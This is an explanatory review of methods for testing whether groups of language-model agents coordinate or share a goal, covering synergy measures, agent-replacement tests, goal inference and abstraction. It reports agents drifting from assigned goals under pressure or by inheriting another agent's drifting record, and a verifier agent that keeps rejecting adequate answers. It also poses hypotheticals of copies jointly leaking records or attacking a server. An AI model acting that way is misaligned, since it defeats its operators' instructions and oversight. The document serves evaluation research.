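*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) turns these ideas into three tests for groups of agents. In each, *X<sub>i,t</sub>* is what agent *i* does in round *t*, and *V<sub>t</sub>* is a signal that describes the whole group, such as its total error.

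**Pairwise synergy** takes two agents' current actions as the sources and their joint next actions as the target:

*I*(*X<sub>i,t</sub>*, *X<sub>j,t</sub>*; (*X*<sub>*i,t*+ℓ</sub>, *X*<sub>*j,t*+ℓ</sub>)) = Un<sub>*i*</sub> + Un<sub>*j*</sub> + Red<sub>*ij*</sub> + Syn<sub>*ij*</sub>

The group's score, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, is the median of Syn<sub>*ij*</sub> over all pairs. It needs no group signal but cannot detect synergy that involves three or more agents.

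**The practical criterion** compares how well the group signal predicts its own future with how well the individual agents predict it:

*S* = *I*(*V<sub>t</sub>*; *V*<sub>*t*+ℓ</sub>) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *I*(*X<sub>k,t</sub>*; *V*<sub>*t*+ℓ</sub>)

A positive value means that the group signal carries more information about its future than the agents' separate contributions add up to.

**The triplet test** begins with *I*₃, the information that three agents jointly carry about the group's next state. It then subtracts the information carried by the best pair among them:

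*G*₃ = *I*₃ − max(*I*₂)

A high *I*₃ means the agents' behaviour is closely tied to the group's result, and a positive *G*₃ means no pair of agents fully accounts for that connection. Riedl again takes the median over all triplets.

### The guessing game

Riedl tested groups of ten agents on a game in which each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50 and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

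Identical agents usually can't win. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140, so they go back and forth forever. They succeed if seven settle on 14 and three on 13, which requires agents with the same feedback to behave differently.

In preliminary runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiment because they seemed to find the game hardest, and ran 200 groups under each of three prompts:

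- **Plain:** the rules, with advice to begin by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the same, plus a description of a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the persona prompt, plus an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think.

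No group received the theory-of-mind instruction without personas, so the experiment can't isolate that instruction's effect. Because the instruction explicitly calls for complementary behaviour, the experiment also tests whether agents can differentiate when told to, rather than whether they would do so spontaneously.

For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess to see whether the agent had gone above or below its share. The group signal was the total error.

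### Shuffled records and short runs

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because unrelated records almost always match slightly by chance. A standard approximation of the average excess is (*m<sub>X</sub>* − 1)(*m<sub>Y</sub>* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits, where *m<sub>X</sub>* and *m<sub>Y</sub>* are the numbers of possible values and *N* is the number of observations. For example, three agents that each guess high or low can produce eight combinations of guesses. With a two-valued target and twenty rounds, the approximation gives an average estimate of about 0.25 bits even when the guesses are unrelated to the target. If each agent has three possible guesses, there are 27 combinations, which is more than the number of rounds.

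Riedl therefore used two categories in the main analysis and corrected the estimates by adding half a count to every possible outcome. He also compared every score with the same measure calculated on surrogate data, which are shuffled copies of the record. The test uses a few hundred shuffled copies, and the *p*-value is the fraction that score at least as high as the real record. Subtracting the median shuffled score from the real score gives a bias-corrected estimate.

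The meaning of the test depends on how the record is shuffled. The record can be laid out as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. A row shuffle redistributes the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total the same but removes any lasting difference between agents. If the real score is higher than the shuffled ones, the score depends on which agent made which guess.

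Riedl's paper gives two descriptions of the other shuffle, which concerns time. In the main text, the shuffle keeps each agent's own pattern over time and breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps them aligned within a round and breaks up their patterns over time.

The difference matters when, for example, two agents never interact and each holds a random bit that it rarely changes. Each agent's next bit is then almost entirely predictable from its current one, so the pair's joint future contains nearly 2 bits of predictable information, about 1 from each agent. The rule that takes the smaller value as the redundancy counts 1 bit as redundant, although the agents share no information, and leaves 1 bit of apparent synergy. The practical criterion is also misleading, since it approaches 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits when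 the group signal is the sum of the two bits.

If the evaluator moves blocks of rounds for both agents together, the shuffled scores will be lower than the real score, and two habitual but unrelated agents will be mistaken for a synergistic group. Shifting each agent's record by a different amount avoids this because it preserves each agent's habits. Riedl instead removed each agent's trend over time and, in a stricter check, compared the groups with simulated agents that follow a simple binary search and ignore each other.

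#### Testing for stable roles

A separate test checks whether agents in a group settle into different roles by comparing three statistical models of their guesses. The simplest includes only round-to-round changes shared by all agents. The second adds a constant for each agent, so that some can consistently guess higher than others. The third also lets each agent's guesses change at their own rate. If adding the constants or the rates significantly improves the fit, the agents differ systematically. The test doesn't require sorting the guesses into categories, so it can work when there is too little data for the information measures.

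### What Riedl found

The success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts, but the groups' behaviour did.

Bias-corrected scores on the practical criterion were above zero under all three prompts (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for plain, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for persona and 0.02 for theory of mind). When each group was tested separately, pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups. After bias correction, pairwise synergy remained significant for the plain and persona prompts but was only marginal for theory of mind (*p* = 0.099).

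The results reversed in a stricter check, in which Riedl used three categories and compared the groups with the simulated binary searchers. Only the theory-of-mind groups then had significant pairwise synergy (*p* = 0.025, against 0.999 for plain and 0.896 for persona). This suggests that much of the pairwise synergy in the other groups came from agents separately reacting to the same feedback. But when Riedl kept the three categories and removed only the time trends, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant pairwise synergy (*p* = 0.991), so the result depends heavily on the method.

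The clearest difference between the prompts was in *I*₃, the information that triplets of agents carry about the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero in plain and persona groups but strongly positive in theory-of-mind groups (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). *G*₃ was around zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so pairs of agents were enough to account for this information. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the group's overall feedback without forming complex three-way arrangements. Stable differences between agents were more common with personas than with the plain prompt, and most common with the theory-of-mind instruction.

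The theory-of-mind groups were therefore more integrated by several measures, yet no more successful than the others.

Riedl also tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted success. Neither did alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, *p* = 0.014). Groups did better when they had both, and each amplified the benefit of the other by about 27%. This fits the game, in which agents have to agree on the direction of a correction but avoid making identical ones. The result is a correlation, though, and it is difficult to estimate because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop synergy. Riedl used only the first ten rounds to make the comparison fair, then had to adjust statistically for the 23% of groups that finished before then.

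A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy. The estimated effect through synergy was 0.034, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.07 (*p* = 0.053). This is weak evidence that it did, especially as the prompt had no significant overall effect on success.

#### Other models

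Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table gives percentages for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts, in that order. The *p*-value combines all of a model's groups.

| Model | Success (%) | Practical criterion, combined *p* | Groups with distinct roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 14 / 5.5 | 1.000 | 86 / 92 / 80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 / 59 / 61 | 0.015 | 68 / 77 / 86 |
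| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 / 75 / 71 | 0.662 | 64 / 77 / 86 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 / 71 / 58 | 0.00024 | 89 / 94 / 97 |

Distinct roles are not enough for useful coordination. The smallest model's agents differed from each other in most groups, yet they usually kept overshooting the target, first in one direction and then in the other. Pairwise synergy was significant for all four models in the combined test, including the smallest, so it doesn't identify groups that coordinate usefully either.

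Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes noticed that the feedback made no sense unless others were changing their guesses, then tried to work out what the others would do and never stopped. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. An evaluator could mistake this endless deliberation for a refusal to cooperate.

### A strong result from weak ones

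About 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a *p*-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, less than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined all 600 *p*-values, the overall *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Riedl doesn't explain the contrast, but both figures can be right. He combined the results with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln *p* over all the groups, so the exact value of every *p* affects the result, even if it is well above 0.05. If each of 600 groups had *p* = 0.2, none would be significant on its own, but the sum would be 1,931, compared with about 1,200 expected by chance, and the combined *p*-value would be far below 10⁻¹⁶.

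The appendix contains evidence of this pattern. On the raw data, the median group scored 0.187 bits above the middle score of its own shuffled records, and the group at the lower quartile scored 0.105 bits above. At least three quarters of the groups therefore scored above chance level, but most by too little to be significant on their own in a short game. When Riedl cut the records at round 15, about 5% of groups were significant, but the combined *p*-value was still 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

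For Llama 3.1 8B, a similar share of groups (3.3%) had *p*-values below 0.05, but the combined *p*-value was 1. Since the shares are almost the same, the difference between the two models' combined *p*-values must come from the groups that were not significant.

A small shift in most groups might be weak synergy, or it might come from a small mismatch between the real and shuffled records, such as the loss of each agent's habits, which would push every group slightly in the same direction. In either case, combining 600 groups makes the evidence for a shift look overwhelming. The shift remained in the comparison with simulated binary searchers, where the median was 0.110 bits. This counts against the simplest version of the mismatch explanation, but agents can have habits that a binary search doesn't reproduce.

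An evaluator can therefore learn little about a group from a single run of this length. They can use the practical criterion to compare one set of several hundred runs with another, for example with and without a message board, but not to certify whether a particular deployed group is synergistic.

### Why groups of copies score badly

The practical criterion has a second difficulty, which matters most for groups of copies. Suppose ten identical agents always do the same thing, and their shared action carries 1 bit that fully predicts the group's next state. The group signal predicts its own future with 1 bit. Each of the ten agents also predicts it with 1 bit, and the formula subtracts all ten:

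*S* = 1 − 10 = −9

With a hundred copies the score would be −99. Adding copies makes the score worse even though the agents are as closely aligned as they could be.

Shuffling doesn't fix this. When agents are identical, a row shuffle only swaps equal guesses, so the table stays the same and the corrected score would be zero. A time shuffle destroys the predictability, which raises the shuffled scores towards zero and leaves the real score far below them.

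The score can be negative even when there is synergy. Suppose two of the ten agents also hold bits whose XOR forms a second part of the group signal, and this part is as predictable as the first. The group signal then predicts 2 bits of its future, one of which cannot be predicted from any single agent. The score is 2 − 10 = −8.

So a negative score for a group of copies doesn't mean that they act separately. The evaluator should also report the redundancy or *I*₃, which is 1 bit for any three of the identical agents. High redundancy matters for safety in its own right, because if each of ten copies can carry out an attack alone, stopping nine still leaves one that can.

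Redundancy between copies doesn't show that they influence each other, so the evaluator still needs the comparison run without communication. Two copies of a model can also do complementary work if they have different instructions, tools or memories. Riedl and Rosas argue that perfectly synchronized or cloned components can provide only redundant information, but they allow for components that differ because of their context.

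### Should claims of emergence rest on information?

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for several different things, including a group outscoring a single agent, and that nobody can compare or properly dispute such claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Rosas helped develop the theory behind Riedl's measures, so the two are defending their own approach.

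This condition is useful partly because it can fail. A developer who claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts has to name the parts and the outcome, so others can check the claim. The decomposition also separates two meanings of integration that people often confuse, being alike and working together. Ten copies of an agent that act identically are integrated in the first sense, while a designer and a tester who depend on each other's work are integrated in the second.

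Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to use, how long a delay to allow or how to define redundancy. An evaluator who treats each agent as a part may reach a different answer from one who treats each team as a part. Researchers have proposed many definitions of redundancy, some based on requirements that can't all hold at once. Riedl and Rosas also place detecting synergy on the lowest step of what they call an evidential ladder, below locating it, showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it.

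Critics could reply that ordinary mutual information is simpler and needs less data. Riedl and Rosas largely accept this, and say they don't want to replace established measures. They value the decomposition more as a guide to what the simpler measures leave out. This seems to be the right role for it in an evaluation. The XOR agents flipping coins meet the proposed condition without any coordination, while a swarm of identical agents fails it even if they attack the same server at the same moment. The condition also doesn't show whether coordination serves a single goal, which needs a different kind of test.

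### Replacing agents

All the measures so far concern prediction. If an agent writes accurate summaries of the group's plans, those summaries will predict what the group does next even if no other agent reads them. To find out whether the agent affects what the group does, the evaluator has to replace it and see what changes.

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, sets out a method for doing this. The causal contribution of agent *i* is

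φ<sub>*i*</sub> = *Y* − *Y*<sub>*i* replaced</sub>

where *Y* is the group's result and the second term is its average result when a baseline, such as random actions, takes the agent's place. In one of Weinberg's tests, two simple programs moved around a grid and earned a bonus for reaching their goals together. They scored 7.69 on average. Replacing the first with random moves reduced the score to 2.82 and replacing the second reduced it to 2.36, so their contributions were 4.87 and 5.33.

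Replacing two agents at once shows whether they depend on each other. Weinberg's formula for this synergy is the loss from replacing both agents minus the two separate losses, and he interprets a positive value as cooperation. As printed, however, the sign is the wrong way round. Suppose a task succeeds (*Y* = 1) only if both agents take part. Replacing either one loses 1, and replacing both also loses 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the agents are duplicates and either can do the job alone, replacing one loses nothing and replacing both loses 1, which gives +1. The evaluator should use the reverse:

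Synergy = *Y*<sub>both present</sub> − *Y*<sub>*i* replaced</sub> − *Y*<sub>*j* replaced</sub> + *Y*<sub>both replaced</sub>

This gives +1 for agents that need each other and −1 for duplicates.

Weinberg's index for the whole group has a related problem when results are negative. The index subtracts the sum of the agents' solo results from the group's result, then divides by the larger of the two, so a negative divisor flips the sign. In a navigation task with an average score of −73.4, Weinberg reports an index of 0.461 and concludes that the group did 46% better than the sum of its parts. By the printed formula, that index means the solo results added up to about −50.3, so the group did worse. The agents' contributions in the same task also suggest this, since replacing any of the three agents with random moves improved the score.

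The tests used simple programs in small games, with 90 episodes in total, so they show little about how the method would work on language-model agents. Weinberg also used a statistical model of the game to estimate the effect of a replacement. An evaluator with access to the agents can instead rerun the task with the replacement in place, which avoids errors from such a model but takes more compute.

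Suppose the evaluator reruns the task with every subset of the three coding agents replaced, and the records leak in 60% of runs when all three are present but never otherwise. Each agent's contribution is then 0.6, and the contributions add up to 1.8, more than the total leak rate of 0.6. Weinberg's method can instead use Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the leak rate when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Each agent joins last in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.2, and the total is 0.6.

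Three agents, each either kept or replaced, have eight possible combinations, or 160 runs at twenty runs each. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so the evaluator would have to test a sample of them. Replacing only one agent at a time takes fewer runs, but it can miss the most resilient groups. If any one of ten copies can complete the attack alone, replacing one copy won't stop it, so each copy's measured contribution will be zero.

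## Testing whether a single goal explains the group

Replacing an agent shows whether the group's result depends on that agent, but not what the agents are trying to achieve. A finance agent that keeps cancelling rented servers and an engineering agent that keeps renting them back would score well on many measures of coordination, even though they have opposite aims. To test for a common goal, an evaluator has to infer the agents' goals from their choices and compare those goals.

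### Inferring a goal from choices

A utility function represents a goal by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that pursues the goal picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To infer a goal, researchers look for a utility function that would make the observed choices good ones. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

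More than one utility function always fits the choices. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same number, so every action is equally good and any behaviour fits. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a function avoids false predictions only because its predictions are empty. An evaluator could also write a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. This function fits the record perfectly but doesn't help predict the next choice.

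Ordinary goals can be hard to tell apart too. A coding agent that always runs the tests before merging code might be trying to produce working software, follow the procedure, or satisfy a reviewer who looks for test logs. These goals lead to the same action until the tests break or the reviewer stops looking. Records of normal work may therefore not show which goal the agent has, and the evaluator has to create situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

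### Comparing two goals

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, changes none of the agent's choices. Before comparing two goals, an evaluator should therefore subtract the average from each goal's utilities and divide the results by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Take three outcomes of a software project: it fails, ships late or ships on time. Three agents have the utilities below.

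| Agent | Utilities | Minus the average | Divided by the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| B | (10, 20, 30) | (−10, 0, 10) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| C | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

A and B have the same goal, although their original numbers look very different. C's numbers are the same as A's in another order, but its goal is the opposite of theirs. The correlation *r* between two normalized rows is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is 1 for A and B and −1 for C with either of them. A simple measure of goal divergence is (1 − *r*)/2, which runs from 0 for identical goals to 1 for opposite ones.

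Intermediate values are harder to interpret. An agent with utilities (0, 2, 1), which prefers shipping late to shipping on time, has a correlation of 0.5 with A. An agent with utilities (0, 1, 100) ranks the outcomes exactly as A does, but its correlation with A is only 0.87. The two would disagree about risk. A is indifferent between shipping late for certain and a coin flip between failure and shipping on time, while the other agent would much rather flip the coin.

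The comparison covers only the outcomes on the evaluator's list. If the list includes only shipping dates, two agents can agree completely on those and still disagree about whether to copy customer records in the process. The correlation is also undefined for a constant utility function, because its length is zero after the subtraction, so an agent with no detectable preferences has no goal to compare.

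### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Since some utility function always fits, a better question is how much a particular function helps to predict what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a score on this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their measure allows for mistakes by assuming that an agent usually, but not always, picks the better action. For a single decision, the probability of action *d* in situation *s* is

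π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β describes how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best and measures the improvement over chance:

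MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of available actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a sequence of decisions, the score adds up the improvements.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, and random guessing has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, the mouse scores 0.28 out of a possible 1.

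A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behavior equally well. This matters for groups because the finance agent and the engineering agent would both get high scores for a goal about keeping servers running, even if one pursued it and the other opposed it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple correction of making the score negative when the agent does worse than random, and an evaluator of groups should always use it.

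Success at an easy task is also weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues had programs cross a small grid to a target region, which they gradually widened. The programs always acted optimally, but their score for the goal of reaching the region fell as it widened, because more of the possible behaviours would have succeeded anyway. For the same reason, twenty agents all completing a trivial task is little evidence of what they have in common.

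#### Failing and not trying

A low score can mean that an agent lacks the goal or that it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one experiment, models had to choose two simulated blocks of unknown height to make the tallest possible tower. Each measurement was noisy, but the model could repeat it as often as it liked. A separate test of how well the model could measure asked it only to estimate one block's height. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would let it average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7.

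All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the rankings.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem by having an agent navigate a grid, then altering the grid without changing its difficulty. The agent performed about as well after the changes, which makes it less likely that it was repeating a familiar pattern of moves.

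An evaluator could apply the ratio to a group by testing each agent alone on its part of the work, then calculating what the group would achieve if every agent did as well when working with the others. A group that falls far short of that result may contain agents with conflicting goals, but it may also just be losing time and information in handoffs.

### Goals that change during a run

An agent's goal may not stay the same long enough to measure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and stakeholder emails encouraging the opposite goal, though none contained an order to change.

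The score for drift through actions compares two runs:

GD<sub>actions</sub> = max(0, φ<sub>baseline</sub> − φ<sub>test</sub>)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. Another score measures drift through inaction, the failure to sell unsuitable stocks that the agent already holds. The inaction score was consistently higher, so an evaluator who looks only for new forbidden actions will underestimate drift.

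When the prompt stated the goal plainly, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced drift, but agents drifted again when they had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. They also advised against using their test to compare later models, because the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already drifted very little.

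In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that newer models largely resist this kind of pressure. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model a fund that the older GPT-4o-mini had been running, along with the record of its drifting decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models seemed to recognize the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

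These were single agents, all running models from 2025 or earlier, but agents in groups routinely take over each other's work. A group can therefore start to behave as if it had a common goal because one agent's record influenced the rest. To detect this, an evaluator can infer each agent's goal separately at the start and end of a run, then compare the two using the same method used to compare the goals of different agents.

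Groups have their own form of drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put their role ahead of the overall task, such as a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. The verifier is following its own instructions, but it is working against the group.

### When several agents count as one

The measures so far take the agent as given. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a simple model with one agent can stand in for a detailed model with many only if the simple model still makes correct predictions when someone changes the system.

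Jørgensen and colleagues first define what it means to respond rationally. Every variable in their models, such as an action or a reward, has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An agent responds rationally to a utility function if its policy has the highest expected utility available, whatever the other mechanisms are. So if the rules of the environment or the other agents' policies change, the agent's policy has to change wherever a different one would do better. The researchers also allow weaker standards of rationality, such as coming close to the best policy.

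An agent is non-trivial if its policy differs in at least two of these circumstances. This excludes a component that always follows one fixed rule. It still allows a constant utility function, because a component that changes its policy for no reason counts as maximizing a constant. An evaluator therefore needs to score predictions as well as apply the definition.

The next step is abstraction. One map, τ, translates the detailed variables into the simple model's variables, for instance by turning the votes of many citizens into one national decision. Another map, ω, translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same result for every change *y* that ω covers:

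P<sub>detailed</sub>(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P<sub>simple</sub>(*V*\* after ω(*y*))

In words, changing the detailed system and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding change in the simple model. The equation must also hold with no change to either. In a strong abstraction, every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed system.

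#### The actor and the critic

Some reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. The system as a whole seems to have the goal of maximizing reward, although neither component has that goal.

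Suppose action 0 leads to a good state 20% of the time and action 1 leads to it 70% of the time. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states' reward probabilities are swapped, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximized the reward directly would have made the same choice as the actor in each case.

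Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the rewards and of the actions' effects, so the single reward-maximizer is a strong abstraction of the pair. Their maps don't cover changes to the critic, which does not appear in the simple model. If someone froze the critic with false predictions, the actor would follow them and the pair would no longer maximize the reward. Anyone who claims that a group acts as one agent should therefore specify which changes the claim covers.

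#### A shared goal without a single agent

Agents can have the same goal and still fail to form one agent. In an example from the same work, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, they both choose 1 and the single-agent model fits.

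#### What Proposition 16 excludes

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a first result about when a collective agent cannot emerge. Proposition 16 concerns a strong abstraction in which the simple model keeps all the information that feeds into the group's decision. If no component behind that decision has a policy that responds to changes in the other mechanisms, the group's decision cannot be a non-trivial agent.

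The proposition offers limited reassurance about language models. A model with frozen weights and fixed instructions arguably has a fixed policy, since the rule that turns its context into actions doesn't change while it runs, but its actions can still vary enormously with what it reads. The proposition rules out a change in the group's policy, but not a harmful policy that the group has had from the start. It also doesn't apply if any component adapts its policy.

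### The voting simulation

Jørgensen and colleagues tested the approach on a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility function that weighs the benefits of the country's pollution against the costs of that pollution and of total world pollution. The interventions made pollution less attractive to individual citizens, as a tax might. The researchers then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent, with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes to the citizens alter their country's goal, and tested it on 500 new ones.

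They compared three voting systems. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the median vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same after the intervention.

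| Voting system | Change in error | Baseline error | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| VCG | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |

Under VCG, a single goal explains each country's choices almost perfectly because the country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utility functions, which has the same form as the individual functions. The small remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country maximizes a single utility function, but the median vote changes fairly smoothly as many citizens' preferences shift, so a single goal can approximate it well.

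Under a random dictator, the country acts only on the goal of the citizen who wins the draw, so it is as unified as a country can be. The model still fails because it leaves out who won. Language-model agents may pose the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that agents tended to follow whoever spoke first, so a group could pursue one clear goal within each run but a different goal from run to run. Pooling the runs would make it look as if the group had no goal. An evaluator should record which agent led each run and also fit the model to each leader's runs separately.

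The low errors for the other two systems are weaker evidence than they seem. For each intervention, the network could set one number in each country's utility function, and the right value could reproduce any level of pollution. The low errors therefore show mainly that the network learned how the interventions affect pollution, and a network that did not model goals might have done equally well. A stricter test would let a country's goal depend only on changes to its own citizens.

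The citizens in this experiment were equations, not language models, and did not produce text or communicate. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the method on language-model agents, for example to check whether two agents that are supposed to debate each other have begun to pursue a shared goal, but they report no such experiments.

### A procedure for language-model agents

An evaluator can test whether a single goal explains the group by changing the agents' instructions and checking which model of the group best predicts the effects.

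1. List the outcomes that matter and each agent's options. The outcomes should be results, such as passing tests or copied files, and not the agents' own actions, because some utility function over actions fits any behaviour perfectly.
2. Write several changes to individual agents' instructions, such as a tighter budget for the finance agent or a new priority for the tester. Include some that set an agent's own assignment against the group's result. Run the group many times under each change.
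3. Set aside some of the changes. Holding back only some runs of each change isn't enough, because a model could memorize how the group reacts to that change.
4. Fit the competing models to the remaining changes. State in advance how an instruction may alter a goal, so that no model can invent a new goal for every change.
5. Compare the models' predictions for the changes set aside.

At least three models are worth comparing. The one-goal model treats the group as a single chooser that selects a combination of actions for all the agents. In the several-goal model, each agent has its own utility function and responds to what it expects the others to do. In an intermediate model, separate agents have the same utility function, so they can share a goal but still get stuck, as in the 0-and-0 example. The evaluator should also include a model without goals, in which agents repeat what they usually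 do.

Suppose two agents maintain a program. Each can write documentation or run tests, so there are four joint actions, each with a probability of 0.25 if the agents choose at random. Normally the first agent runs the tests and the second writes the documentation. In a change that the evaluator held out, the first agent gets new instructions to write documentation. It does so, and the second agent takes over the tests.

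The one-goal model gave this joint action a probability of 0.9, since the group needs both jobs done. The several-goal model was certain that the first agent would follow its instructions but couldn't tell what the second would do, so it gave the joint action a probability of 0.5. Their scores above chance are

log₂(0.9 / 0.25) = 1.85 bits

log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

The one-goal model scored 0.85 bits higher on this choice, but one choice proves little because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the one-goal model always gives its top prediction a probability of 0.9 and splits the other 0.1 equally among the remaining three joint actions. Each time its top prediction is wrong, it scores log₂(0.033 / 0.25) = −2.91 bits. With one mistake in ten choices, it averages 1.37 bits, which is above the several-goal model's 1 bit, but with three mistakes its average drops to 0.42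 bits.

The evaluator should average over all the unseen changes and calculate the uncertainty from whole runs, since choices within a run depend on each other. If the procedure can't distinguish a group with a shared assignment from one with planted conflicts, its result for an unfamiliar group is uninformative. The evaluator can repeat the test for subgroups, including coalitions whose goal is a mixture of their members' objectives.

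### Objections

One objection is that flexible models overfit. A one-goal model with enough freedom can describe a group of rivals by giving the highest utility to whatever outcome their rivalry produces. A several-goal model can overfit even more easily because it has more utility functions to adjust. Testing both models on unseen changes helps, but only if those changes differ enough from the ones used for fitting. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions only because it correlates with the true one. They also note that a low score may just mean the evaluator measured the wrong outcomes.

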